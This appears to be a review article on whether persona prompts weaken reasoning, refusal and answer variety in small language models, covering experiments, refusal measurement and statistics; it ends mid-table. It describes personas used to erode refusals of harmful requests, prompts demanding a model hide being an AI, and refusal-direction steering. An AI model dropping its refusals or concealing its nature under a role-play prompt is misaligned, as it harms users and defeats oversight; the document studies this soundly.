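# Whether persona prompts suppress deliberation and refusal in small language models

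## Personas, reasoning and refusal in small language models

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as somebody, such as an expert, a fictional character, a member of a social group or a person with given traits. It usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. People use persona prompts to build character chatbots, to simulate survey respondents and to try to get better answers. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes the intuition behind this last use, which is that a role gives the task context and so helps the model draw on relevant knowledge. The practice is popular, but the evidence for it is mixed, and *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) notes that results can conflict even within a single study.

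Small language models have up to about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough to run on a single graphics card. A strong persona might push out other things these models learned, so that they reason less, refuse less and give more formulaic answers.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) prompted Mistral-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. With no persona, the model gave the answer 35/36, explaining that only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, falls below 3. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3. A larger model acting as judge scored the first answer 9 out of 10 and the second 1.5.

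Now imagine a third version in which the model is a pirate, must stay a pirate, and must never admit to being software. The pirate might skip the counting and shout out a number. He might decline, on the ground that pirates don't do fractions. Or he might count correctly and dress the result in sea talk, which is roughly what happens in a milder example from Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page by the company that hosts many open models. There, a system prompt tells Zephyr-7B to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. None, the model replies, because helicopters are flying machines and not food. (It does list a plate of grog among the foods.)

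### Three claims and a causal question

The imaginary pirate runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Under a strong persona, a small model deliberates less.
2. It refuses less.
3. Its answers vary less.

Deliberation means written reasoning that weighs considerations and affects the answer. Neither length nor accuracy alone shows it. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the mathematician persona made Mistral-7B more verbose and more likely to use step-by-step formatting, but its average score on maths questions fell from 9.05 to 6.10. The model would have seemed to reason more if judged by word count. The same researchers found that expert personas also lowered scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, which was scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, with no written reasoning.

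A refusal is a response that declines a request. Declining a harmless request is a false refusal, so whether fewer refusals are good or bad depends on the requests. A model may also refuse less because it produces incoherent or broken text, called degenerate output, instead of helping. Many papers therefore measure the unsafe-response rate, often called the attack success rate, which is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe.

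The third claim concerns response collapse, in which different questions, samples or personas receive nearly the same answer. It can conflict with the second claim, because refusals are among the most formulaic things a chat model writes. A persona that removes them could make the answers more varied, even if every answer opens with the same greeting.

If a persona lowers both deliberation and refusal, the drop in deliberation may cause the drop in refusal, because the model would have recognised the harm if it had reasoned more. Alternatively, the prompt may replace the character that refuses, with reduced reasoning as a side effect. Making the model reason before it responds in character would help in the first case but do little in the second.

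### Where the default assistant comes from

A chat model receives its role and the conversation as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Software called a chat template builds this sequence from the system message, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and adds control markers to show where each message begins. The model then continues the sequence. Language models have no built-in handling of roles, according to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, and only some support a system message. Any influence that an instruction such as "you are a pirate" has on the reply comes from training.

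"No persona" is an ambiguous baseline because some chat templates add a system prompt by default. The template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tells the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. Their successor, Qwen3, has no default system prompt, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025). Hu and colleagues left such defaults in place for their no-persona condition and tested an empty prompt separately. The shortest form of one of their twelve personas is "You are a helpful assistant," so nearly the same sentence appears in both the no-persona condition and a persona condition.

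Training gives a language model the default character that a persona prompt can displace. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. To predict a story well, it has to represent what the people in it want and how they talk. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the model learns in this way to simulate many characters, and that post-training, in which developers reinforce good replies in dialogues, selects and refines one of them. They call this character the Assistant, and the model uses it by default when nobody assigns another.

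Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. In their account, training a model to give reply *y* to message *x* makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*. This explains some otherwise odd results. For example, models that learn to slip insecure code into simple programming tasks also start to express a desire to harm people, presumably because somebody who does one is more likely to do the other. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and much of their evidence comes from large commercial models.

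When developers reinforce polite refusals of harmful requests, the Assistant becomes the kind of character that declines them. If refusal is only a trait of that character, a prompt that installs a different character should weaken it, and a more thorough replacement should weaken it more. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude from three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default character, which would make such a replacement fairly easy.

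But post-training might also add something closer to a content filter, which acts on the output whichever persona is speaking. Marks and colleagues allow for this and report a result that points towards it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list headed as instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting and hence no Assistant turn, and the model changed the subject every time. Because Sonnet 4.5 is a very capable model and anthrax is an extreme topic, this is weak evidence about how a 7-billion-parameter model playing a pirate would respond to a request for a phishing email. The title of *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives the opposite ordering, in which refusal depends on the persona.

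Experiments on this question use activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour without changing the prompt. The most relevant vector here is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

### Reasoning before the answer

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One way to get it is to ask, either with a phrase such as "let's think step by step" or with worked examples that show the reasoning, as *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes. This kind of reasoning and the persona both depend on instructions. If the instructions conflict, as when a model is told to play a gruff pirate and also to reason in careful steps, it has to follow both within the same few hundred words.

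The other way is to train the model to reason first, in a separate block called a thinking trace. Qwen3 is useful here because its models can work with or without the trace. To switch thinking off, the chat template places an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and the model goes straight to its answer. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models learned the two modes through a four-stage process. The smaller ones, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned them by distillation from larger teacher models. They first trained on outputs the teachers had written in both modes. Then they generated their own replies, and training moved their token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

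When the Qwen team taught its flagship models to combine the two modes, it drew the thinking examples from mathematics, code, logic and science problems, while the non-thinking data included role-playing and creative writing. The flagship models could have learned to associate playing a character with not thinking, and the small models distilled from them could have picked up the same association. This is speculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. An explicit flag marked the mode in the training data, and a later stage of reinforcement learning covered many more kinds of task. If the association survives at all, persona prompts would be more likely to produce thin reasoning traces than to eliminate them.

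It is also unclear whether the reasoning trace contains the character's thoughts or working notes for producing the character. If the model generates the trace in character, a pirate persona should also reason like a pirate, perhaps less carefully. If the trace is working notes, the reasoning could stay sober even when the answer is in the pirate's voice. Marks and colleagues raise the same uncertainty about the default assistant and leave it open.

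Refusal doesn't require written reasoning, since ordinary chat models refuse many harmful requests without producing a trace. Reasoning doesn't guarantee refusal either. Hu and colleagues tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to produce long reasoning. Neither refused any of the harmful requests, with or without a persona, although the experimenters cut each response off at 256 tokens, so the judge may sometimes have seen only unfinished reasoning. A shorter trace could still make refusal less likely within a given model. Testing this would require varying the persona and the reasoning separately, either by switching thinking on and off under a fixed persona or by writing the trace in advance and changing only the persona. Qwen3's thinking switch allows the first, and Hugging Face documents a way to prefill the reasoning for the second.

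### Kinds of persona, weak and strong

The term "persona" covers prompts that have little in common. Expert personas tell the model that it has some expertise. Hu and colleagues used expert personas of three lengths, from "You are a mathematician." to a description of about 150 tokens. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) varied how narrow the expertise was, down to an expert in the properties of the ceiling function. It also tested personas that consist only of a name or a favourite colour, which should make no difference.

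Sociodemographic personas assign the model to a group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to write one. They differ in whether the prompt addresses the model as the person, describes the person or stages an interview, and in whether it names the group or hints at it with a surname. Some prompts only ask about a persona. The templates in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), for example, ask how a given person would label a text, which pushes the model much less towards adopting that persona.

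Personality personas assign traits to the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas. Its evil persona is a man called Alex who takes satisfaction in the pain he causes. Fictional characters, such as a pirate, come with a way of speaking and a setting as well as traits.

Safety roles are a special case because their prompts are about refusal. Hu and colleagues wrote a safety monitor prompt, which raised refusal rates in their tests, and a compliant assistant prompt with "a strong bias toward action and completion rather than deliberation or refusal". If a model reasons less and refuses less under the second prompt, it has followed an instruction. Evidence that personas themselves suppress reasoning and refusal would have to come from a persona whose prompt doesn't ask for less of either, such as a sea captain.

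Persona prompts differ in strength as well as kind. A strong prompt assigns a role and also demands immersion in it. For example, *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark in which one model plays the human user of a computer-operating assistant, tells that model to "Stay fully in character" and adds, "Do not announce that you are role-playing." A long prompt isn't necessarily a strong one. The 150-token mathematician prompt never tells the model to hide that it is an AI, and the default assistant persona may persist under roles like that. Lu and colleagues observed that their models would typically take on a role such as lawyer while still introducing themselves as language models. Results on expert personas, which make up much of the literature, therefore can't simply be applied to immersive characters.

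### Why small models might behave differently

There are three reasons to expect personas to do more damage in small models, and all of them are hypotheses.

The most obvious explanation is limited capacity. A model with fewer parameters may have less to spare for solving a problem while keeping up a voice. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that in their 7 and 8 billion parameter models, a persona prompt engages instruction-following at the expense of recall. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), persona effects on reasoning benchmarks were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

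Safety training may also be shallower in small models, which often learn by copying larger ones and pick up only what the training examples contain. Hu and colleagues attribute the zero refusal rate of the two R1-trained models to training examples that included no safety data, and say that learning from them erased the original models' refusals. In a less drastic case, a small model might reliably refuse plain harmful requests but have seen few examples in which such a request was addressed to a character.

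The third is sensitivity to wording. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Large models were also affected, but the remedies the researchers tried worked only in the largest, most capable ones. If small models react this strongly to such details, some of the apparent effect of a persona may come from changing the prompt at all.

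There is also a decent argument that personas would do less in small models than in large ones, because playing a character takes skill. Marks and colleagues compare a model's odder mistakes to those of an author who can't write the character any better. A weak model prompted to play an elaborate pirate may manage the vocabulary and little else. It would then still behave like the default assistant and refuse what it always refused. Size may also be the wrong variable. Hu and colleagues found that, among models of similar size, those whose training had made them more responsive to system prompts lost more accuracy under a persona and also gained more from the safety monitor.

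## How the effects are measured

A pirate prompt changes more than who is speaking. It puts extra text before the question, it asks for an unusual style, and it may forbid sentences such as "As an AI, I can't help with that", in which chat models often refuse. Comparing a pirate prompt with an empty one can't show which of these changed the answers. A fairer test gives the same questions to the same model under five conditions:

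| Condition | Example | What a difference from the row above would show |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | An empty system prompt | |
| Neutral text | A paragraph about tides | The effect of any extra text |
| Style only | "Talk like a pirate." | The effect of the voice |
| Weak persona | "You are a pirate. Talk like a pirate." | The effect of the identity |
| Strong persona | The same, plus "Stay in character and never mention being an AI." | The effect of demanding immersion |

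From the second row on, the prompts should be equally long, with neutral text filling out the shorter ones, because prompt length can affect refusal. *OffTopicEval* (2025) expanded a system prompt from one paragraph to eight and counted how often models refused off-topic requests. In one of these tests, the refusal rate of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 2.5% to 23.5%, while the extra paragraphs barely changed accuracy on the questions that models were supposed to answer. Those paragraphs also contained instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. Adding neutral text instead, such as a paragraph about tides, would isolate it.

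Each condition also needs several wordings and several sampled answers per question. A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a borderline request on one attempt and comply on the next. With one wording and one sample, an experimenter can't tell a persona effect from chance. *No for Some, Yes for Others* used a larger design. It expanded each text to be labelled into ten prompts with different personas and paraphrases, then ran the resulting sets of 30,000 to 50,000 prompts on 16 models.

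### Persona or wording?

In small models, wording can matter more than the persona. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. They used five personas from a public dataset, including Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding. Under each persona, the models rated statements such as "Is talkative" on a five-point scale.

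The researchers prepared five versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona description, the task instruction, the statement, and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5, I to V or A to E). Switching versions should not change the meaning. Combining them gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and statement, or 3,125 per statement across the five personas.

Schwager and colleagues recorded the model's probability for each answer option instead of sampling answers. To compare two prompts, they calculated the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities. This is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other, measured as the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. If all the probability is on 2 under one prompt and on 4 under the other, the distance is 2. If half the probability shifts by one step, the distance is 0.5.

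The averages below compare supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona and statement. The Big Five Inventory measures traits such as extraversion, and the Short Dark Triad measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

| Model | Big Five Inventory | Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.78 |
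| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Rewording or reformatting a prompt moved the answer by half a step to a full step. Answers varied less in the larger Qwen and Llama models than in the smallest ones, but in the Ministral and Gemma families they varied more in the larger models.

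To compare this instability with the effect of the persona, the researchers calculated how much of the total variation each part of the prompt explained. They took the spread among all 3,125 prompts (based on squared distances) and the spread that remained among prompts with the same persona. If fixing the persona removes 20% of the spread, the persona's share is 0.2. They did the same for the other four parts and combined the shares:

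artefact share = (sum of the four wording and format shares) / (that sum + the persona's share)

For example, if the wording and format shares add up to 0.3 and the persona's share is 0.2, the artefact share is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. In most models, the artefact share was above 50% for most statements. The persona explained almost nothing in the smallest models and more as size approached 14 billion parameters, though the artefact share for some statements stayed above 50% even at that size. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% in most models. Changing the task instructions or answer symbols generally had a larger effect than rewording the persona or the statement. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instructions, and Llama models to the symbols.

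An artefact share above 50% is less damning than it looks, because the formula compares four components with one. If all five explained equal amounts, the share would be 80%. A share above 50% means that wording and format together outweigh the persona, even if no single component does. The personas were also mild. As Schwager and colleagues acknowledge, a description like Antonia's may contain little that bears on the questionnaires, and a pirate or a murderer might have a stronger effect. Some of the rewordings aren't obviously equivalent (one version of Antonia drops the camera and adds economic pressure), but rewording the persona had one of the smallest effects, so this can't explain the main result.

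The experiment measured single-symbol answers, so it can't show whether wording affects reasoning or refusal as much. It is still a good reason to distrust a result that rests on one phrasing of one persona, particularly in a model with less than a billion parameters. Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging each persona's answers over all the wordings, although they haven't tested whether the averages match human answers. The task instruction also needs care, because two of their five versions told the model not to overthink, which would spoil any test of deliberation.

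### Did the model adopt the persona?

A model may also fail to adopt the persona in its prompt. If a model told to act as a pirate never really adopts that persona, its unchanged refusals are weak evidence of what it would refuse as a pirate. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how deeply a model adopts a persona and how much its behaviour changes as a result. It uses 30 test items, with GPT-4.1 classifying each response according to a rubric, and reports two summary scores from 0 to 1.

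Persona-Adoption Depth combines five measures of identity. They cover whether the model introduces itself as the persona, whether it denies or conceals being an AI, and whether it admits to playing a part. For one item, the model is asked to step out of character and say who it is, and for another, to say how it relates to the default assistant. Value Drift combines six measures of behaviour. Five cover how the model answers moral questions and whether it refuses harmful requests in a single exchange and over a longer conversation. The sixth tests whether the persona claims knowledge it couldn't have, for instance whether Voldemort claims unlimited mastery of Python.

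The most useful result for the five-condition test comes from GPT-4.1 playing Voldemort. With four different prompts instructing the model to role-play or answer as him throughout, depth was 0.91 to 0.99 and drift was 0.56 to 0.66. With only "You are Lord Voldemort.", depth was 0.85, but drift fell to 0.18. The bare name was nearly enough to make the model adopt the identity, but most of the change in behaviour came with the instruction to stay in the role. Researchers who tested only the bare name could easily conclude that villain personas are fairly harmless.

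Depth and drift diverged in other cases too. GPT-4o scored 0.81 for depth when playing Spiral, a mystical persona that Berczi and colleagues borrowed from an earlier description, yet it refused all 40 harmful prompts. A Marie Curie persona reached high depth with almost no drift, partly because Value Drift counts only changes towards harm. Value Drift also combines refusals with moral opinions, so a study of refusal should report the refusal items separately.

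The scores depend on the model and on how the questions are worded. Under a Voldemort system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached a depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which some trained personas acknowledged playing a role fell from 0.95 to 0.45. Changing the judge mattered less. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the depth score for GPT-4.1's Voldemort stayed the same and its drift score fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Most configurations had only eight samples per question, and the main comparison included no small models, so its scores can't be assumed to hold for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the same questions could be run on one.

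### Token limits and thinking settings

Most experiments cap the number of tokens a model may generate. If the reasoning and the answer share this allowance, a long thinking trace can use it all up before the answer arrives. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens. It got 93.1% right with thinking switched off and 56.9% with thinking switched on. The limit cut off 62.6% of the thinking responses. Those that finished were right 99.0% of the time, and those that didn't were right 31.8% of the time, thanks to a procedure that salvaged a number from the unfinished text. The overall accuracy is just the weighted average:

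0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

Suppose a pirate persona adds sea talk to every trace without making the reasoning worse, so that 25% of the responses finish instead of 37.4%. If the other two percentages stay the same, accuracy falls by eight percentage points to 48.6%. The drop would look like damage to the model's reasoning, although the persona had only made the traces longer.

Two versions of the same small model can easily hit a cap on response length at different rates. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B reached a 2,048-token cap on 25.7% of maths problems after one training method and 12.5% after another, so the paper treats the comparison in thinking mode as descriptive only. Every study should therefore report the share of truncated responses in each condition, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends for every evaluation of a reasoning model.

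A separate allowance for the answer can also help. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared a total limit of 512 tokens with a setup that ended the thinking after 512 tokens and then allowed 1,500 more. Where the tighter limit had truncated many responses, the new setup reduced truncation by 26 percentage points for SmolLM3-3B on maths and by 98 points for Intern-S1-mini on a letter task. (It raised the total allowance as well, so the separation can't take all the credit.)

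A difference in the thinking setting can also be mistaken for an effect of the persona. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, sampled 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority verdict, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think tended to comply more with thinking on. If an experimenter accidentally left thinking on for a pirate persona and off for the baseline, these models could refuse less as pirates even if the persona had no effect. The setting also doesn't guarantee a particular amount of reasoning, which is why *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured the thinking tokens that models used instead of relying on the requested budget.

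### Measuring deliberation

The length of the thinking trace is the easiest measure of deliberation, but it is a poor one because harder questions produce both longer traces and more mistakes. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), the length of Qwen3-4B's traces had a correlation of −0.25 with accuracy. The correlation almost disappeared among traces that followed the same plan and differed only in wordiness. Longer traces did help some models that hadn't been trained to reason, such as Mistral-7B on grade-school maths.

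Very long traces can also indicate faulty reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided maths solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into tenths by length. Accuracy peaked at 91.1% in the third-shortest tenth and was 24.4% in the longest. Some long traces are loops. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) counted repeated runs of four tokens and found that repetition rose with length, with Qwen3.5-4B scoring above 0.6 on one benchmark. A persona that shortened such traces might improve the model's answers.

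Counting self-corrections is a more direct measure of deliberation. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched for terms such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider", and "wait" made up about 97% of the hits in DeepSeek-R1's output. The count therefore depends heavily on which words are included, and researchers disagree on the list. According to *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), three earlier lists have 10, 17 and 35 words, and one published dictionary leaves out "wait". Counts should be relative to length, as in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which reports markers per 1,000 characters.

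Personas make word lists even less reliable. A list can miss a correction when a model playing a pirate writes "belay that" and fixes a sum, and it can count reflection when a nervous character writes "wait" without checking anything. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a better criterion, counting a passage as reflection only if it verifies, reconsiders or corrects the reasoning, or tries another approach. Someone has to read the traces to apply this criterion, preferably without knowing which prompt produced them.

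For harmful requests, the relevant measure may be whether the model recalls a rule against helping. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) uses a judge model, which reads the trace and a few safety policies and scores each policy 1 if the trace explicitly reasons about it and 0 if not. The score is meaningful only if the model wasn't prompted to reason this way. For example, a template in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) includes an instruction to cite the relevant policy excerpts, so a high score under that template would mostly show that the model follows instructions.

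None of these counts shows that the reasoning affects the answer. To find out, researchers interfere with the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the trace, the model probably didn't need it. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the cutting test, which it credits to Lanham and colleagues (2023):

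score of step *i* = log *p*(answer | question, full trace) − log *p*(answer | question, trace before step *i*)

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.3 when the second half is missing. The score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the score is 0 and the second half made no difference. Results are harder to interpret when mistakes are inserted into the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models put an answer stated in the trace ahead of their own correct computation. If the answer changes, the model may only have copied the last number it saw, so the altered trace shouldn't state a final answer.

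The same idea works for refusals. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and then five responses from each trace. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, responses from the same trace would vary as much as responses from different traces. In all four models they tested, three of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, fixing the trace made the outcome much more consistent, so the trace partly determines whether the model refuses.

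Ri and colleagues measured how early in a trace the outcome is settled. They cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If a fraction *q* of the eight are refusals, then 4*q*(1 − *q*) measures how open the outcome still is. It is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what a 95-to-5 split would give. When the text of a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, the outcome was already fixed about 74% of the time. In those cases the switching isn't deliberation in the sense used here, because it doesn't affect the answer, though the trace may read like careful weighing.

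These findings are compatible if the opening of the trace largely determines whether the model refuses. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 received a request for help with identity theft. It refused every time its trace began with "someone is asking me" how to do this, but almost always complied when the trace began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it. The two openings differ mainly in who wants the information. A persona could plausibly change that first sentence, and therefore whether the model refuses, without shortening the trace. Researchers could test this by placing traces written under the neutral prompt under the pirate prompt and seeing whether the refusals return.

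### Measuring refusal

Keyword matching labels a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes little compute, but it can undercount or overcount refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human annotators identified, mostly because the models declined indirectly. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), keyword patterns flagged half of the responses as refusals, more than the human annotators did.

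The patterns in the latter paper agreed with the human majority 80% of the time, but they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance because they flagged half of the responses. Cohen's κ corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 here. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement.

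Strong personas are a particular problem for keyword matching because many lists of refusal phrases include "As an AI", including the one in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. A model that must never mention being an AI can't use that phrase, but it may still refuse with something like "Ye'll get no poison from me, ye scurvy dog", which keyword matching will count as compliance. Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests both with and without the persona, and the list catches 95% of the plain refusals but only 60% of the pirate-style ones. The experimenter will record 171 refusals without the persona and 108 with it, so the persona will appear to suppress refusal even though it had no effect on the refusal rate.

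In most comparisons, judge models identify refusals more accurately than phrase matching. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. A judge also needs a rubric that accounts for responses written in character. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), the judge counts a response as a refusal only if it clearly expresses unwillingness or inability, and is instructed to ignore sarcasm, mockery and criticism in a character's voice. Under this rubric, a pirate persona that changes the subject hasn't refused, even though it hasn't helped the user. *Blind Refusal* (2026) classifies such responses separately as deflection, and its judge agreed closely with two human reviewers (κ of 0.89 and 0.93).

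A judge can agree with human raters on most responses overall and still be wrong about many in a single condition. Human raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) agreed with the main judge on 94.8% of the responses they checked. But in one control condition, the judge counted 32.3% of the responses as successful attacks, and the humans counted far fewer. In a persona study, people should therefore label a sample of responses from every condition, including the strong persona, without knowing which condition each response came from.

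The raters in that study also recorded whether each response was coherent. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* classified responses in its steering experiments as refusal, compliance or degenerate output, which keeps broken text from being counted as compliance.

A hypothetical case shows how much the split can change. A small model answers 200 harmful requests, once without a persona and once as a pirate, and the number of refusals falls from 180 to 150:

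| | Refuses as a pirate | Doesn't refuse as a pirate |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses without a persona** | 140 | 40 |
| **Doesn't refuse without a persona** | 10 | 10 |

The 150 requests on which the model behaves the same way both times provide no evidence of a change, so McNemar's test uses only the 50 that flipped. If the persona had no effect, flips in each direction should be about equally common. The statistic is (40 − 10)²/50 = 18, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, so the model does refuse less with the pirate persona.

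Suppose that 25 of the 40 new non-refusals are incoherent, and that all the other non-refusals in the table are genuine compliance. The persona then created 15 new cases of compliance and removed 10. The same test applied to compliance gives (15 − 10)²/25 = 1, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence for a drop in refusals is unchanged, but there is no good evidence that the pirate persona makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests, although a paper that reported only refusals would give that impression.

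The test assumes one response per request. If a request has several samples or paraphrases, the responses to it aren't independent, and counting them separately would exaggerate the significance. In that case, the experimenter should compare refusal rates request by request.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the share of n-grams (runs of *n* words) that are distinct. The answers "aye, it be so" and "aye, it be not" contain six two-word runs, of which four are distinct, so the share is 0.67. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, so the texts being compared should have similar lengths.

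Counting distinct n-grams does not detect answers that make the same point in different words. To detect these, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They then average the similarity over all pairs of answers. But a shared voice can make unrelated answers score as similar. The style-only condition shows how much of the similarity comes from the voice.

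The first sentence often shows that an answer is formulaic. Replacing the topic, names and numbers with blanks reduces "Arr, ye be askin' about taxes" and "Arr, ye be askin' about volcanoes" to the same template. The share of answers that open with the most common template is easy to calculate and understand, but a model can begin every answer the same way and still say something different each time.

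When answers fall into categories, such as the options in a survey, the inverse Simpson index gives the effective number of different answers. The chance that two randomly chosen answers match is the sum of the squared shares, and the index is 1 divided by that sum. For four answers with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, which gives 3.33 effective answers. For two answers with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.82, which gives 1.22.

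All these measures depend on which answers are compared. Repeated samples for one question, answers to different questions and answers from different personas can each lose variety while the others stay varied. Studies of whole simulated populations also measure coverage, uniformity and complexity. Refusals also need separate treatment. In the hypothetical case above, 90% of the responses without a persona were refusals. If all refusals count as one answer and everything else as another, the index is 1.22. With the pirate persona, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the index rises to 1.6, even if all the non-refusals are identical.

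## Effects on the accuracy of reasoned answers

Accuracy is easier to measure than deliberation, because many test questions have a known right answer. But a model playing a pirate may reason carefully and still be marked wrong because the scoring program can't read an answer written in pirate speech. Some of the largest reported drops in accuracy seem to be due more to formatting than to worse reasoning.

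Early research mostly used large commercial models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some never tested a model without a persona. The results conflicted. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported gains on questions posed without worked examples, while a study of 162 roles in system prompts (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) found no reliable benefit. Three of the researchers in the second study had reported in 2023 that social roles such as friend or teacher did better than a generic helpful assistant, but that comparison doesn't show that either role is better than none.

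*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) reported implicit biases in how models reason when given a persona. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) found that role-play prompts can make reasoning worse, and proposed combining a model's answers with and without the persona. Later studies added small open models and more varied prompts. They still disagree about whether personas help, but differences in their designs explain much of the disagreement.

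### A role with no room to reason

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters 200 questions from each of three medical tests. MedQA has multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA has multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA requires an answer of yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract.

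Each question came in five wordings, two of which assigned a role. On MedQA, one began "You are a medical expert" and the other "You are a physician taking a medical licensing exam". Replies were limited to ten tokens, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent for the four instruction-tuned models. Consistency is the share of the five wordings that produced a model's most common answer to a question, averaged over all questions. A question answered A, B, B, B and A would score 0.6.

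| Test | Model | Plain instruction | Medical expert | Physician role-play | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
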